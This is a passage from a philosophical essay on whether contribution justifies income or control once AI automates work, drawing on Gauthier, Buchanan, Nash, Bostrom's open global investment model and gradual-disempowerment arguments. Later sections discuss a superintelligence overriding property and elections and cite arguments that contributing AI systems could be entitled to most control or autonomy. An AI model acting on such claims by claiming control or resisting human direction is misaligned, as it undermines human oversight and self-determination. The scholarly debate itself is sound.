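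The workers' protection from robbery is at stake, as well as their income. Gauthier's proviso forbids bargainers to start from an advantage that they gained by making others worse off. Buchanan shows that the proviso binds only people who expect to gain from cooperating with each other. Under the theory, an owner who gained nothing from other people would have no duty even to leave their homes alone. The workers in the automated economy would lack this protection even though each of them produces something.

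A theory with this consequence is difficult to accept. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, replies that theories of this kind can include more people than Gauthier suggests, and can justify equal moral standing for all human persons in some respects. That would be a large improvement, but equal standing might protect people from assault without giving them any share of what AI produces.

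The contribution principle can rest on fairness instead of self-interest. In the fairness version Buchanan describes, people who benefit from others' contributions owe those contributors something in return. The motive is more attractive, but this version still leaves out anyone who can't contribute. Both versions include what Buchanan calls the reciprocity thesis, that only people who contribute, or at least could, have any right to social resources.

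### Who decides what it takes to contribute?

Buchanan contrasts the reciprocity thesis with a much more modest claim. In some voluntary ventures, only those who help to create a product may have a claim to share in it. This allows for people to have other rights because of their needs, or simply because they are persons. Buchanan calls views that recognize such rights subject-centered, because they base rights on the person rather than on that person's power to help or harm others. The example of someone who can't work is a strong objection to the reciprocity thesis, but it doesn't count against the modest claim.

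His most original argument is that the ability to contribute depends partly on how a society chooses to organize itself. Someone with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability might be unable to manage the contracts and written instructions of a modern economy, but could participate fully in a hunting-and-gathering society. A complicated economy benefits people who can cope with it and excludes some who can't, so choosing between it and a simpler one is a question of justice. We can't use the contribution principle to make that choice, because we can't apply the principle until we know who is able to contribute.

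Such a choice can greatly change a worker's marginal product, as the bakery shows. With the robot there to replace them, each of the five bakers has a marginal product of only 3 loaves. Suppose a law forbids robots to bake. The five bakers still make 300 loaves and the robot still packs, so the bakery's output doesn't change. But if a baker leaves, nobody can take over, so each baker's marginal product is 20 loaves again. The contribution principle would justify a wage of 3 loaves without the law and 20 with it, but it provides no basis for deciding whether to pass the law.

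Buchanan's argument shows that no one can justify full automation by pointing out that most people deserve very little once it has arrived. But it doesn't show that a society should choose the arrangement in which more people can contribute. The ban does no harm only as long as all five bakers stay, and a general ban on automation could make everyone much poorer.

### When the exception becomes nearly everyone

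If it is unjust to leave even one disabled person with nothing, then contribution is not the only thing that matters, and full automation isn't needed to prove it. But the number of exceptions does affect how well a theory can accommodate them.

Many theorists postpone dealing with those exceptions. John Rawls developed his theory of justice for the simpler case of a society whose members all cooperate fully, and many critics objected to this. Buchanan reports that Rawls confirmed to him in conversation that justice also covers people who don't contribute. Starting with the simple case may be reasonable when it describes most people, but under full automation it would describe almost nobody.

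Suppose ten people make 101 each, for a total output of 1,010, and an eleventh can't work. A minimum income of 20 for the eleventh costs the others 2 each, and contribution still determines about 98% of all income. In the automated economy, which has the same output, the same minimum requires the owner to give 19 to each of ten workers, or 190 in all. If we credit the owner with what the machines make, contribution still determines most of the total income, but it is the main source of income for only one person out of eleven.

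However, the burden doesn't keep growing. If the owner's output rose to 100,000, a minimum of 20 would take less than 0.2% of it, leaving the owner with 99,810 and everyone else with 20. Under full automation, preventing poverty could therefore take only a small share of output, even if almost nobody could earn a living. Anyone who still objected would have to object to the inequality.

People's motives could change too. Workers have a selfish reason to support those who can't work, because they might lose the ability themselves. Someone who lives on income from machines has less need of that insurance. And people replaced by machines would not think of themselves as exceptions, since they would be as able to work as before.

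### Accepting the result

A defender of the contribution principle could accept that most people would deserve very little. Imagine two islands with no contact, where everyone lives comfortably by fishing. On one island, somebody invents machines that multiply output a thousandfold. The people on the other island now produce almost none of the world's output, but they catch as many fish as ever, and the invention does not seem to have wronged them. If a share near zero isn't unjust in this case, the judgment premise needs support beyond the size of the share.

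Under full automation, most people would live among the machines' owners, not on an island of their own, and would need some of the same land and energy. Someone who could still live well on what they produced would have a weaker complaint than someone whom competition from the machines had priced out of food and housing.

Someone who accepts a share near zero for workers must also accept it for idle owners, which leaves most of the output without anyone who deserves it. An owner could still claim that output as lawful property, but that is a claim of entitlement, which needs its own defense.

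### Limiting the principle to economies that need people

Another reply is that the contribution principle was never meant to apply under full automation. Perhaps we reward contributors because we depend on one another, and the principle no longer applies when that dependence ends.

In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns examine five benefits of work. They argue that four of them (income, the chance to excel, community and meaning) would be available elsewhere if people had a basic income and more free time. Only social contribution, which they define as doing things that other people need, is inseparable from work. People could still build houses for fun, but this wouldn't be a contribution, because anyone who needed a house would have robots build it.

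Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that losing the benefit people get from contributing may matter less than we expect. Contributing is important now because people need each other's work, and it would lose much of that importance if machines did nearly all the work. Their argument is about the benefit to contributors, not what others owe them in return, but it extends naturally to pay, since it would be odd to reward people for meeting a need that no longer exists.

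Such a limit needs a justification beyond avoiding a counterexample. Mutual dependence is a plausible one, but it is a matter of degree. The labor share could take decades to fall from half of output to 1%, and any date on which contribution stopped counting would be arbitrary. A society could avoid this by dividing only the output from human work according to contribution and sharing the rest equally. Contribution would then govern about half of all income at first and 1% later.

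If this reply is right and contribution stops justifying income once people no longer need each other's work, then it can't justify the owners' income either.

Dependence might not end completely. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns distinguish functional care, such as feeding and washing someone, from affective care, such as listening to someone and loving them. They expect machines to take over most functional care but not affective care, which they think requires emotions that machines lack. The two are also hard to separate, since a parent feeding a baby is usually talking to it too. If they are right, some people would still be contributing something that others need.

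### Marx on contribution and need

Marx expected reward by contribution to be temporary. Under his system of labor certificates, two people who do the same work receive the same amount, even if one has several children to support and the other has none. Marx blamed this on judging people only as workers. But he thought a society could not have a better standard until its economy allowed one. Need could replace contribution only after production had grown enormously, people were no longer tied to a single narrow occupation, and work had become something they wanted to do for its own sake.

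Full automation would meet some of these conditions. It could bring abundance, and it would free people from narrow occupations because they would no longer have jobs. But it would not make useful work a central part of their lives, and under "from each according to his ability," most people would have to contribute very little.

Marx thought distribution by need required more than abundance. He held that the way a society divides consumer goods follows from who owns the means of production, which in his communist society are already common property. If a few people owned the compute, his theory would give us no reason to expect distribution by need, however much the machines produced. Marx therefore supports the view that the contribution principle is temporary, but not the view that automation alone would end it.

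Distribution by need would also leave some questions open, because some things would stay scarce. If two people want the same beach house and neither needs it, need can't determine who gets it.

### Combining contribution with equality and need

Miller's theory in *Principles of Social Justice* is probably the best-known alternative to relying on a single principle. He argues that each principle applies to a particular kind of human relationship. People in close communities, such as families, should share according to need. People who work together for their own separate benefit, as colleagues usually do, should be rewarded according to desert, which here means contribution. People should be treated equally as citizens.

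The claim people have as citizens answers the zero-share argument. A baker replaced by a robot keeps that claim in full, even though their claim as a contributor is now weak. Someone who can't work is in the same position today. Contribution can still justify paying one colleague more than another without implying that a person who contributes nothing should get nothing.

But it isn't obvious which relationship should govern the output of machines. We could treat what a company's AI systems make as the product of a workplace, in which case desert applies and hardly anyone deserves it. We could also treat it as a resource that citizens share, in which case equality applies. When few people work together, desert applies to less, which gives us some reason to treat the output as shared among citizens. However, equal citizenship most clearly requires equal votes and equal treatment by the courts,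 and we need a further argument to show that it requires equal incomes. One such argument is that very large differences in wealth would undermine political equality. Even if that argument succeeds, it does little to support the claims of people in countries without AI companies.

The table applies several rules to the automated economy, again assuming that the owner does no work.

| Rule | Each worker | Owner |
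|---|---|---|
| People keep what they and their property produce | 1 | 1,000 |
| All output in proportion to personal work | 101 | 0 |
| A minimum of 20, which the owner pays for | 20 | 810 |
| Workers keep what they make, everyone shares the rest equally | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| Equal shares of everything | 91.8 | 91.8 |

The last two rows are almost identical, although only the first of them gives weight to contribution. Under full automation, then, a society could keep rewarding people for what they personally add without creating much inequality, and the difficult choice would be what to do with the other 1,000.

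### Willingness and past work

Perhaps people should be rewarded for being willing to contribute, since it isn't their fault that a machine can do their job. Many philosophers accept that people can deserve something only because of things they are responsible for, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the responsibility principle. People are more responsible for their willingness to work than for whether anyone needs their work.

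One of the entry's examples suggests a limit to this reply. An athlete trains for years and makes many sacrifices, but the organizers cancel the competition. She deserved a chance to compete, but it would be strange to say she deserved the medal. Similarly, a willing baker might deserve a chance to be useful, or some sympathy, without deserving the income of someone who had baked the bread.

It would also be hard to tell who was willing to work. When nobody needs to work, people can say they would have worked if asked without ever having to do it. If everyone who said so received the same reward, rewarding willingness would amount to giving equal shares to everyone except people whose disabilities prevent them from forming such an intention.

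Displaced workers might instead deserve compensation. Diners who fall ill because a restaurant carelessly served spoiled food deserve compensation although they did nothing to bring about the harm, so they are one counterexample to the responsibility principle. But the restaurant was negligent, whereas a company that automates may only have competed, and we don't usually think a shop owes compensation to a rival whose customers it wins. The comparison fits better when a company misled its workers about their job security.

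Past work gives people a firmer claim. The Stanford entry describes another widely accepted rule, the temporality principle, under which people can deserve something only for what they have already done. Retired workers meet this condition. Even Gauthier, who worries about people who take more than they give, exempts the elderly because they have already earned their benefits by working. This is a good argument for honoring pensions, but it doesn't help people who grow up after full automation.

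### Does the argument prove too much?

The scope premise may be too strong. A rule for rationing water in a drought can be a good rule even if it would be silly in a flood, and the contribution principle may be similar.

Other principles also fail in extreme cases. If there is one dose of a medicine and half a dose cures nobody, dividing it equally would waste it. If one patient's treatment would use up everything a society produces, distribution by need could leave everyone else with nothing. If one bad result were enough to reject a principle completely, we would have to reject equality and need along with contribution. A more reasonable conclusion is that none of the three is the whole of justice.

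Miller's *Justice for Earthlings* gives a more general reason to doubt the scope premise. He holds that principles of justice always belong to particular social contexts, and that philosophers should defend only principles that people could feasibly apply. On this view, a principle isn't defective just because it fails in a world very different from ours.

The comparison with rationing is imperfect because nobody enforces a water ration during a flood, but people could well go on appealing to contribution under full automation, especially to defend the fortunes of those who own the machines. Anyone who does so can't also say that full automation is outside the principle's scope. The zero-share argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that a principle must give acceptable results in any economy where people use it to justify who gets what.

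Full automation is also less remote than most cases philosophers invent, since many researchers expect it within a century or so. We should still be cautious about the judgment premise. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns warn against imposing one era's values on people who may live in a very different era. Their warning applies more to judgments about status and inequality than to those about hunger, because people who can't get enough to eat will be badly off whatever their society values.

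### Three possible verdicts

The argument could lead to three different verdicts on contribution, each of which needs a different further premise.

| Verdict on contribution | Further premise |
|---|---|
| It is never a ground for income | Whenever contribution seems to justify a share, something else really justifies it |
| It is one ground among several | People also have claims of justice that don't depend on what they add |
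| It is a ground only under certain conditions | Contribution stops mattering when those conditions end, for example when people no longer need each other's work |

The zero-share argument gives almost no support to the view that contribution never grounds a claim. A student who hands in no essay gets no marks for it, but this doesn't show that essays shouldn't count. Similarly, people who add little may be owed little for their contribution, even if contribution matters a great deal when it is large. Rejecting contribution-based claims altogether requires an argument about ordinary cases. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, when someone seems to deserve an economic benefit, the claim either fails or is really another kind of justice claim. Behrle's objection that workers can't take full credit for what they add doesn't go as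 far, because it still leaves them some credit.

The conclusion that contribution is one of several grounds for a claim requires much weaker assumptions. It does assume that some claims rest on other grounds, but most people already accept this when they say that society owes support, and not merely charity, to people who can't work. It doesn't require a principle that holds in every possible economy, and it is compatible with Buchanan's modest claim about people who help create a product.

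Choosing between this verdict and the conditional one is harder, but an example helps. Suppose two neighbors receive the same comfortable income from an automated economy. One spends years keeping lonely people company in a way no machine can, while the other watches films. If the first neighbor deserves even slightly more for this, contribution still counts after most human work has become unnecessary. If a machine could have kept those people company just as well, the visits made little difference, and any reward would be for kindness or effort.

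The conditional verdict could allow for the first neighbor on the grounds that people still depend on each other for company, if for little else. The two verdicts would then agree about that neighbor and almost everyone else. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns would rather not leave such work to whoever is willing to do it, since much of it now falls on women, often without pay. They argue that everyone should do an equal share of it, in which case nobody would have done more than anyone else to deserve a larger income.

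## Does contributing to AI give anyone a claim to control it?

The zero-share argument is about income, but people also appeal to contribution when arguing about who should direct AI. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* argues that AI companies trained their systems on creative work from around the world, so people deserve control over AI as well as a share of the profits. The founder of an AI company could make the same argument for a much smaller group. Both arguments need another premise to get from "we built it" to "we should direct it".

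People can deserve a reward for making an AI system without deserving power over everyone the system affects. The builders of a hospital, for example, deserve their pay, but that doesn't entitle them to decide which patients the doctors treat. Their pay is between them and the people who hired them, while authority over the hospital affects patients who had no part in building it.

Control is also harder to divide in proportion to contribution. Suppose three people contributed 50%, 49% and 1% of a product and receive votes in the same proportions, and a decision needs more than half the votes. The first person can block any decision but needs the support of one of the other two, no matter which, to pass one. The person with 1% therefore has exactly as much power as the person with 49%. Measured by the Shapley value, the first person has two thirds of the power and the others have a sixth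 each.

### Property, responsibility and competence

Ownership would connect contribution to control if people own what they make and may direct what they own. But owning something normally gives a person control over the thing, not over other people. A car's owner can't tell other drivers where to go. When an AI system decides who gets a loan or what a whole country reads about an election, whoever directs it is governing other people, and it isn't obvious that owning the system justifies that. The argument from property also favors owners whether or not they contributed, and makers often don't own what they make. An investor who built nothing gets votes by buying shares, while an engineer who built a great deal may have none.

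Developers might instead claim control because they are responsible for the harm their systems do, and it would be unfair to blame them for an accident they had no power to prevent. This is a good argument for letting them withhold a dangerous model or shut it down, but not for letting them choose what everyone else uses AI for. A carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes without a say in where people drive them. If an accident could do far more damage than a company could repay, the people at risk also have a good reason to want a say in preventing it.

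The people who built a system may understand it best, but that doesn't necessarily make them the best judges of how to use it. An engineer might know better than anyone whether a dam will hold, yet not be the best judge of whether to flood the valley. Competence also differs from contribution because it concerns how well someone would decide now, and an outsider who had no part in building a system might have better judgment than its founders.

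In the long run, a claim to control based on competence may favor AI over people. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes a view common inside Anthropic that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. Executives at rival companies objected publicly in November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as designing a cancer drug, and said that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. If he is right, greater skill entitles neither AI nor its developers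 to govern.

Contributors do have a claim to a more limited say. Members of an orchestra can reasonably expect to help choose what they play, and writers can reasonably expect a company to ask before it trains a model on their work. These claims cover a shared project or one's own work and don't include authority over outsiders.

### Why a small share of control is worse than a small income

In the automated economy, a minimum income of 20 would make each of the ten workers twenty times richer and still leave the owner with 810. Now suppose people also vote on what the AI systems do, and each person gets one vote for every unit they produce. The owner, who makes 1,000 of the 1,010 units, has 99% of the votes. If each worker had twenty times as many votes, the workers would have 17% between them. The extra votes would make no difference because the owner could still outvote them, whereas a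 little extra income makes a big difference to someone poor.

The workers would also depend on others to keep paying the minimum income. If the owner pays it voluntarily, the owner can stop next year. If a government collects it as a tax, the workers are safe only while the government has to answer to them. Control doesn't have the same weakness, because people who control the AI systems can vote themselves an income. Even a comfortable income may not let workers gain control later, since the people who hold the votes may refuse to sell them.

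Most people may not need a say in everything AI does, as long as they keep control of their own lives. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn observe in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that most people would much rather have guaranteed power over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power. They conclude that it would be desirable to spread power widely enough for individuals to control their own lives and immediate circumstances, for example through inalienable rights. Such rights could protect people who have no vote on anything else, but, like a minimum income, they last only as long as someone upholds them.

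### Buying a share of control

People who can't earn control by contributing might be able to buy it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and that people all over the world be able to buy their shares. Pension funds and governments could also invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any single country. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies or single them out for punitive taxes.

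Bostrom wants to rely on property laws that already work, and to give powerful people in many countries a stake in protecting the arrangement. Rival countries could invest in the leading project instead of racing against it. These reasons have little to do with who deserves what. He thinks the present system roughly approximates the model and tentatively prefers it to a national project or a new international body.

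Shares normally give their owners both profit and votes, but a company can separate the two. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class. The second and third might be restricted to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the third might go to founders and other key parties. The table applies these numbers to an imaginary company with 10,000 shares that all earn the same profit.

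| Class | Votes per share | Number of shares | Part of the profit | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9,000 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 10 | 900 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 84.7% |

The owners of class C shares control the company for 1% of the profit. Their votes don't depend on contribution, even if supplying money counts as contributing, because someone who buys a share from another investor gives the company nothing but still gets the votes.

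Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 also separates profit from control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale. Shares on sale carry one vote each, but *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that Amodei and six other people will have 50.1% of the voting power through a single special share. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company in August, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that a separate trust elects most of the board, and points out that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns. The special share would give the seven, who are the company's co-founders,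 50.1% of the votes however much of the work they had done, although their control may look like a reward for contribution.

### What someone without capital gets

Someone with no savings and no labor to sell can't buy a class A share. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have "very little influence per person". A steady wage wouldn't help for long either, because a worker who saves 1 unit can buy 0.1% of a company worth 1,000 but only 0.001% once it is worth 100,000. Under this model, therefore, the people who get a say are mainly those who have money before AI makes the companies enormously valuable.

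Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares for people who can't afford them and let those people decide democratically how to use the votes. People without shares could also benefit from taxes, foreign aid and philanthropy. If AI made the resources of space available, someone who owned 1,000 galaxies could donate 0.1% of them and give every living person about ten solar systems. Only the shares would give poor people any control over the companies, and only if an organization that answers to them had chosen to buy some.

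Bostrom's main reply to complaints about unfairness is to ask what the alternative is. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. If the United States nationalized AGI development and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be higher, at about 0.96. Bostrom also doubts that such a project would stay under democratic control. Even Vice President Harry Truman didn't know about the Manhattan Project until after President Roosevelt's death.

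The comparison is much less favorable for control than for profit. Suppose a few founders hold a fraction t of the votes, and the rest are distributed among everyone else with a coefficient of g. The coefficient for all the votes is then about 1 − (1 − t)(1 − g). If g is 0.90, as for stocks, and founders own all the class C shares in the table, the result is 0.98, which is worse than under nationalization. If founders hold 50.1% of the votes, as at Anthropic, it is 0.95, which is hardly any better. Bostrom says both profit and votes would ideally be widely spread, but founders who want to stay in charge have good reason to keep the votes.

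Critics have also objected that the model would give enormous fortunes and influence to founders and early investors whose work put everyone else in danger. If the critics are right about the danger, these people's contribution was negative. Bostrom has replied that they invested their time and money under the existing rules, which creates a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He adds that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, such as with an extra 10% tax on incomes above $1 trillion. This defense is reasonable, but it relies on people's entitlements under the existing rules rather than the value of their contributions.

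One company could also use AGI to seize power. Bostrom argues that his model provides two checks, because both the company and the host government would have significant power over what happens. But someone who owns no shares and lives in another country has little influence over either.

### Being at risk as a ground for control

The earlier paper by Bostrom and colleagues bases people's claims on the risk they bear. Its example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still share the risk of creating superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people across a very wide range of abilities. Fairness therefore requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. Under open global investment, however, she would own part of an AI company only if somebody bought shares for her.

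The paper also argues for a guaranteed minimum that uses a tiny fraction of a very rich world's resources. If the world economy became 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, 5% of its output would be enough to give everyone $40,000 a year. The paper puts less weight on how generous the rich are on average than on ensuring that their generosity never falls to zero. Its third aim, continuity, is to avoid chaos and unnecessary concentration of wealth and power. This aim comes closest to open global investment because it partly protects people's existing positions. None of the three aims depends on what people contribute.

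Bostrom and colleagues argue that people deserve a share of AI's benefits because they bear its risks, but bearing those risks seems an even better reason to give them a say. If an AI disaster killed the girl, nobody could compensate her, so her interest is in preventing it. This argument also avoids the problem with the hospital builders, because authority would go to the people the decisions affect. Since a catastrophe could kill anyone, the argument supports something close to an equal say for everyone. Eight billion people can't vote on every safety test, so they would need representatives, and no existing body represents all of them.

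### Would a superintelligence honor these claims?

Shares, votes and rights are useful only if something enforces them. Some writers on AI expect that shares in AI companies will one day buy whole galaxies. Skeptics reply that property survives because states protect it by force, and that a superintelligence could be stronger than any state. It might then ignore records of who owns what. Even if it cared about people, it might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

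Property is more likely to survive if AI systems keep following their developers' written specifications. Existing companies and governments could then remain in charge, and the rich people who run them would have good reason to keep money and shares valuable. But the people who write the specifications might have far more control than the shareholders, most of whom have no direct way to influence what an AI system values.

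Bostrom intends his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence and expects that people may need different institutions afterwards. The skeptics' doubt is a strong reason not to rely on shares beyond that point. But a superintelligence that ignored shares could also ignore elections, so the doubt doesn't make contribution, or any other ground, a better basis for control.

### If AI systems do the work

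Taken literally, the argument that whoever does the work should have control favors the AI systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. Engineers can reply that their share of the code understates their contribution, because they decide what the code is for. Under full automation, AI systems could make those decisions too. If control should follow contribution, people would then have a claim to very little control.

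Whether an AI system can hold a claim depends on the kind of claim. A legal claim requires only a law that recognizes it. Companies have no feelings, but they can own property, sign contracts and sue, and *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AIs the same powers. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Assadi argues that AIs with property rights would come to rely on the property system, so they would not undermine it by killing people or stealing from them. His argument is based on human safety, so it could succeed even if AIs deserved nothing.

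A moral claim also requires, at least, that things can go well or badly for the claimant, and nobody knows whether that is true of AI systems. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* holds that legal autonomy for AIs could have moral value beyond its benefits to people, and questions the common assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal.

Anyone who thinks control over AI should go to those who contribute to it, but only to humans, needs a reason to exclude AI systems that contribute. They could say that an AI system's work counts as its owner's contribution. But slaveholders could have said the same about the people they enslaved, and if AI systems can hold moral claims, whether anyone may own them is part of the dispute. Or they could say that only humans count. But then being human matters more than contributing, and it is hard to explain why being human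 isn't enough to give people who contribute nothing a say.

A more consistent answer is that contribution determines the size of a claim, but only beings with interests of their own can have one. This excludes AI systems only as long as they have no interests. If it turned out that they did, they would be entitled to most of the control, because they would be contributing the most. A defender of contribution therefore can't guarantee that people will keep control.

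Basing control on equality instead of contribution wouldn't guarantee that humans keep it either, because digital minds might be able to copy themselves. If a thousand people and one digital mind each had a vote, and the digital mind made 9,999 copies of itself that could also vote, the digital minds would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom and colleagues describe three unattractive options: deny equal votes to some minds that are just like human ones, restrict the creation of new minds, or let political power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. One version of the first option would make each new mind share its creator's vote. The thousand people would then keep almost all the votes, but each of the 10,000 digital minds would have only one ten-thousandth of a vote.

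## What happens to people's bargaining power when their work is not needed?

Even a strong claim to a share of AI's output or to a say over AI does a person little good unless someone honors it. Workers have often gotten a share without relying on goodwill, because they could refuse to work. Full automation would make that refusal harmless, and several writers on AI expect people to lose much of their political power as a result.

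### How bargainers divide a gain

Each side's disagreement point is what it would have if the two sides didn't agree. In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational bargainers would divide a gain, given their disagreement points. He assumed that they would waste nothing, that identical bargainers would get identical results, that the units for measuring satisfaction wouldn't affect the outcome, and that removing an option nobody would have chosen wouldn't either. The only rule that meets all four conditions picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points.

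Suppose owners and workers can produce 100 together and neither can produce anything alone. If the workers get w, the owners get 100 − w. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, w × (100 − w), so the workers get 50. Now suppose the owners buy machines that can produce 99 without any workers. The owners won't accept less than 99, so the two sides have only 1 to bargain over. The product becomes w × (1 − w), and the workers get 0.5. They may work as hard as before, and total output hasn't changed, but their income has fallen by 99%.

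Under Nash's rule, if both sides care only about the amount of money, each gets what it would have had without a deal plus half the surplus from cooperating. The Shapley value for two players gives the same split. Gauthier's rule also gave this result in a similar example, but he offered it as an account of fairness. Nash's rule can also roughly predict what self-interested people would settle for, whether or not the settlement is fair.

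Real bargains may split the surplus unevenly. Poor workers, for whom the first few units of income matter most, have more to fear if talks break down. If their satisfaction rises with the square root of their pay, Nash's rule gives them only 33.3 of the original 100. A strong union or a favorable law can help them win more than half. Economists represent such advantages by giving each side a weight, which sets its fraction of the surplus. The table shows what workers receive at two weights if they can produce nothing alone.

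| Owners' output without workers | Surplus | Workers' income with half the surplus | Workers' income with nine tenths of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 90 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single worker can lose leverage long before the whole workforce does. With one robot in the bakery, the owner loses only 3 loaves if one baker resigns, down from 20 without the robot, but would still lose 203 of 303 loaves if all five bakers went on strike. With five robots, the owner would lose only 15 of 315 loaves in the same strike. A union can therefore stay powerful through much of the transition and lose its power near the end.

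### Why the claim and the threat disappear together

Once the owners have their machines, output falls by 1 if the workers leave. As with the bakers, that loss is both the workers' contribution and the most they can threaten to take away. Employers pay workers to avoid that loss, even if they dispute that contribution is a good reason for paying anyone or have never thought about justice.

Workers' claim based on contribution and their threat to stop working both depend on how much output would be lost without them, so full automation removes both. In the past, many people with little power still had a strong claim based on contribution. A farm laborer with no vote and no union could point out that there would be no harvest without laborers. Under full automation, people with no leverage would lose that argument too. They would have to appeal to something like need or equality, and they would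 have no way to pressure an owner who wasn't persuaded.

People who contribute nothing to production can still have bargaining power if they can disrupt it. Suppose the owners can produce 100 units of output alone, but a crowd can cut that to 60 by blocking the roads to their data center. The two sides then have 40 units to bargain over, and an even split gives the crowd 20. The contribution principle gives the crowd no claim to those 20 units because it contributed nothing, but the owners have a practical reason to give them up. The owners would no longer have that reason if machines could clear the roads.

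How much power people would keep depends on how they gained it. If ordinary people gained political rights because the rich needed their work, full automation would directly undermine those rights. If they gained them because they could riot, the outcome would depend more on who controls the police.

### From the workplace to the state

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the argument about wages to politics. Drago and Laine begin with why states and large companies have reason to look after ordinary people. People bring in money through taxes and profits, and they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens gains when they earn more, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts. Similarly, technology companies have offered free meals and laundry because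 their engineers could leave for a competitor.

Rentier states, by contrast, get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil, so they need only enough workers to extract and export it, and educating everyone else brings in no extra money. Drago and Laine expect AI to put other governments, and companies too, in the same position. AI requires a great deal of capital, a few organizations are likely to control it, and it can earn money without many workers. Its owners and the governments that tax them would then lose their incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, and expect it to be stronger than the curse of oil because oil runs out and an oil state still needs soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace.

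They apply this to the hope that some jobs will survive because customers prefer humans. Most parents might want a human teacher for their children, but that doesn't give anyone with money a reason to fund a school. Trammell's argument about human services has the same limit, because people can spend most of their income on each other's performances only if they have an income.

Drago and Laine also suggest a warning sign that the curse is taking hold, which is governments relying on taxes from AI companies about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Such reliance would show that a government depends less on its citizens' work, but not that it had stopped caring about them, since Norway treats its citizens very well.

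*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without supposing that anyone plans to seize power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without people, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Harmful industries could use AI when people refuse to work for them, and unions would lose leverage because employers would have an alternative to human workers.

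The same reasoning applies to governments. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and police can stand aside while others overthrow a government that has antagonized them. Automated forces would remove both checks, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew. Elections might continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring the voters.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the profits to influence laws and public opinion. Redistribution can also shift the problem instead of solving it, because people would then depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on taxes from their work. In Nash's terms, the payments raise people's income without improving their disagreement point, because the government could stop paying.

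In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Dario Amodei said that the balance of power in a democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". He also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Critics accuse him of exaggerating what his company's products can do, but his remark about democracy could be right even if his jobs forecast is wrong.

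*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is a fair challenge, since people who are losing power still have some and could use it to slow the process down. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition makes this difficult, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose out to one that doesn't.

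### Did elites share power because they feared revolution?

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why nineteenth-century European elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. In some years the poor can overthrow the government, although a revolution would destroy part of the economy. The rich can offer them money in those years, but everyone knows the payments will stop once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise of future payments more believable, because the poor can keep using it to set taxes.

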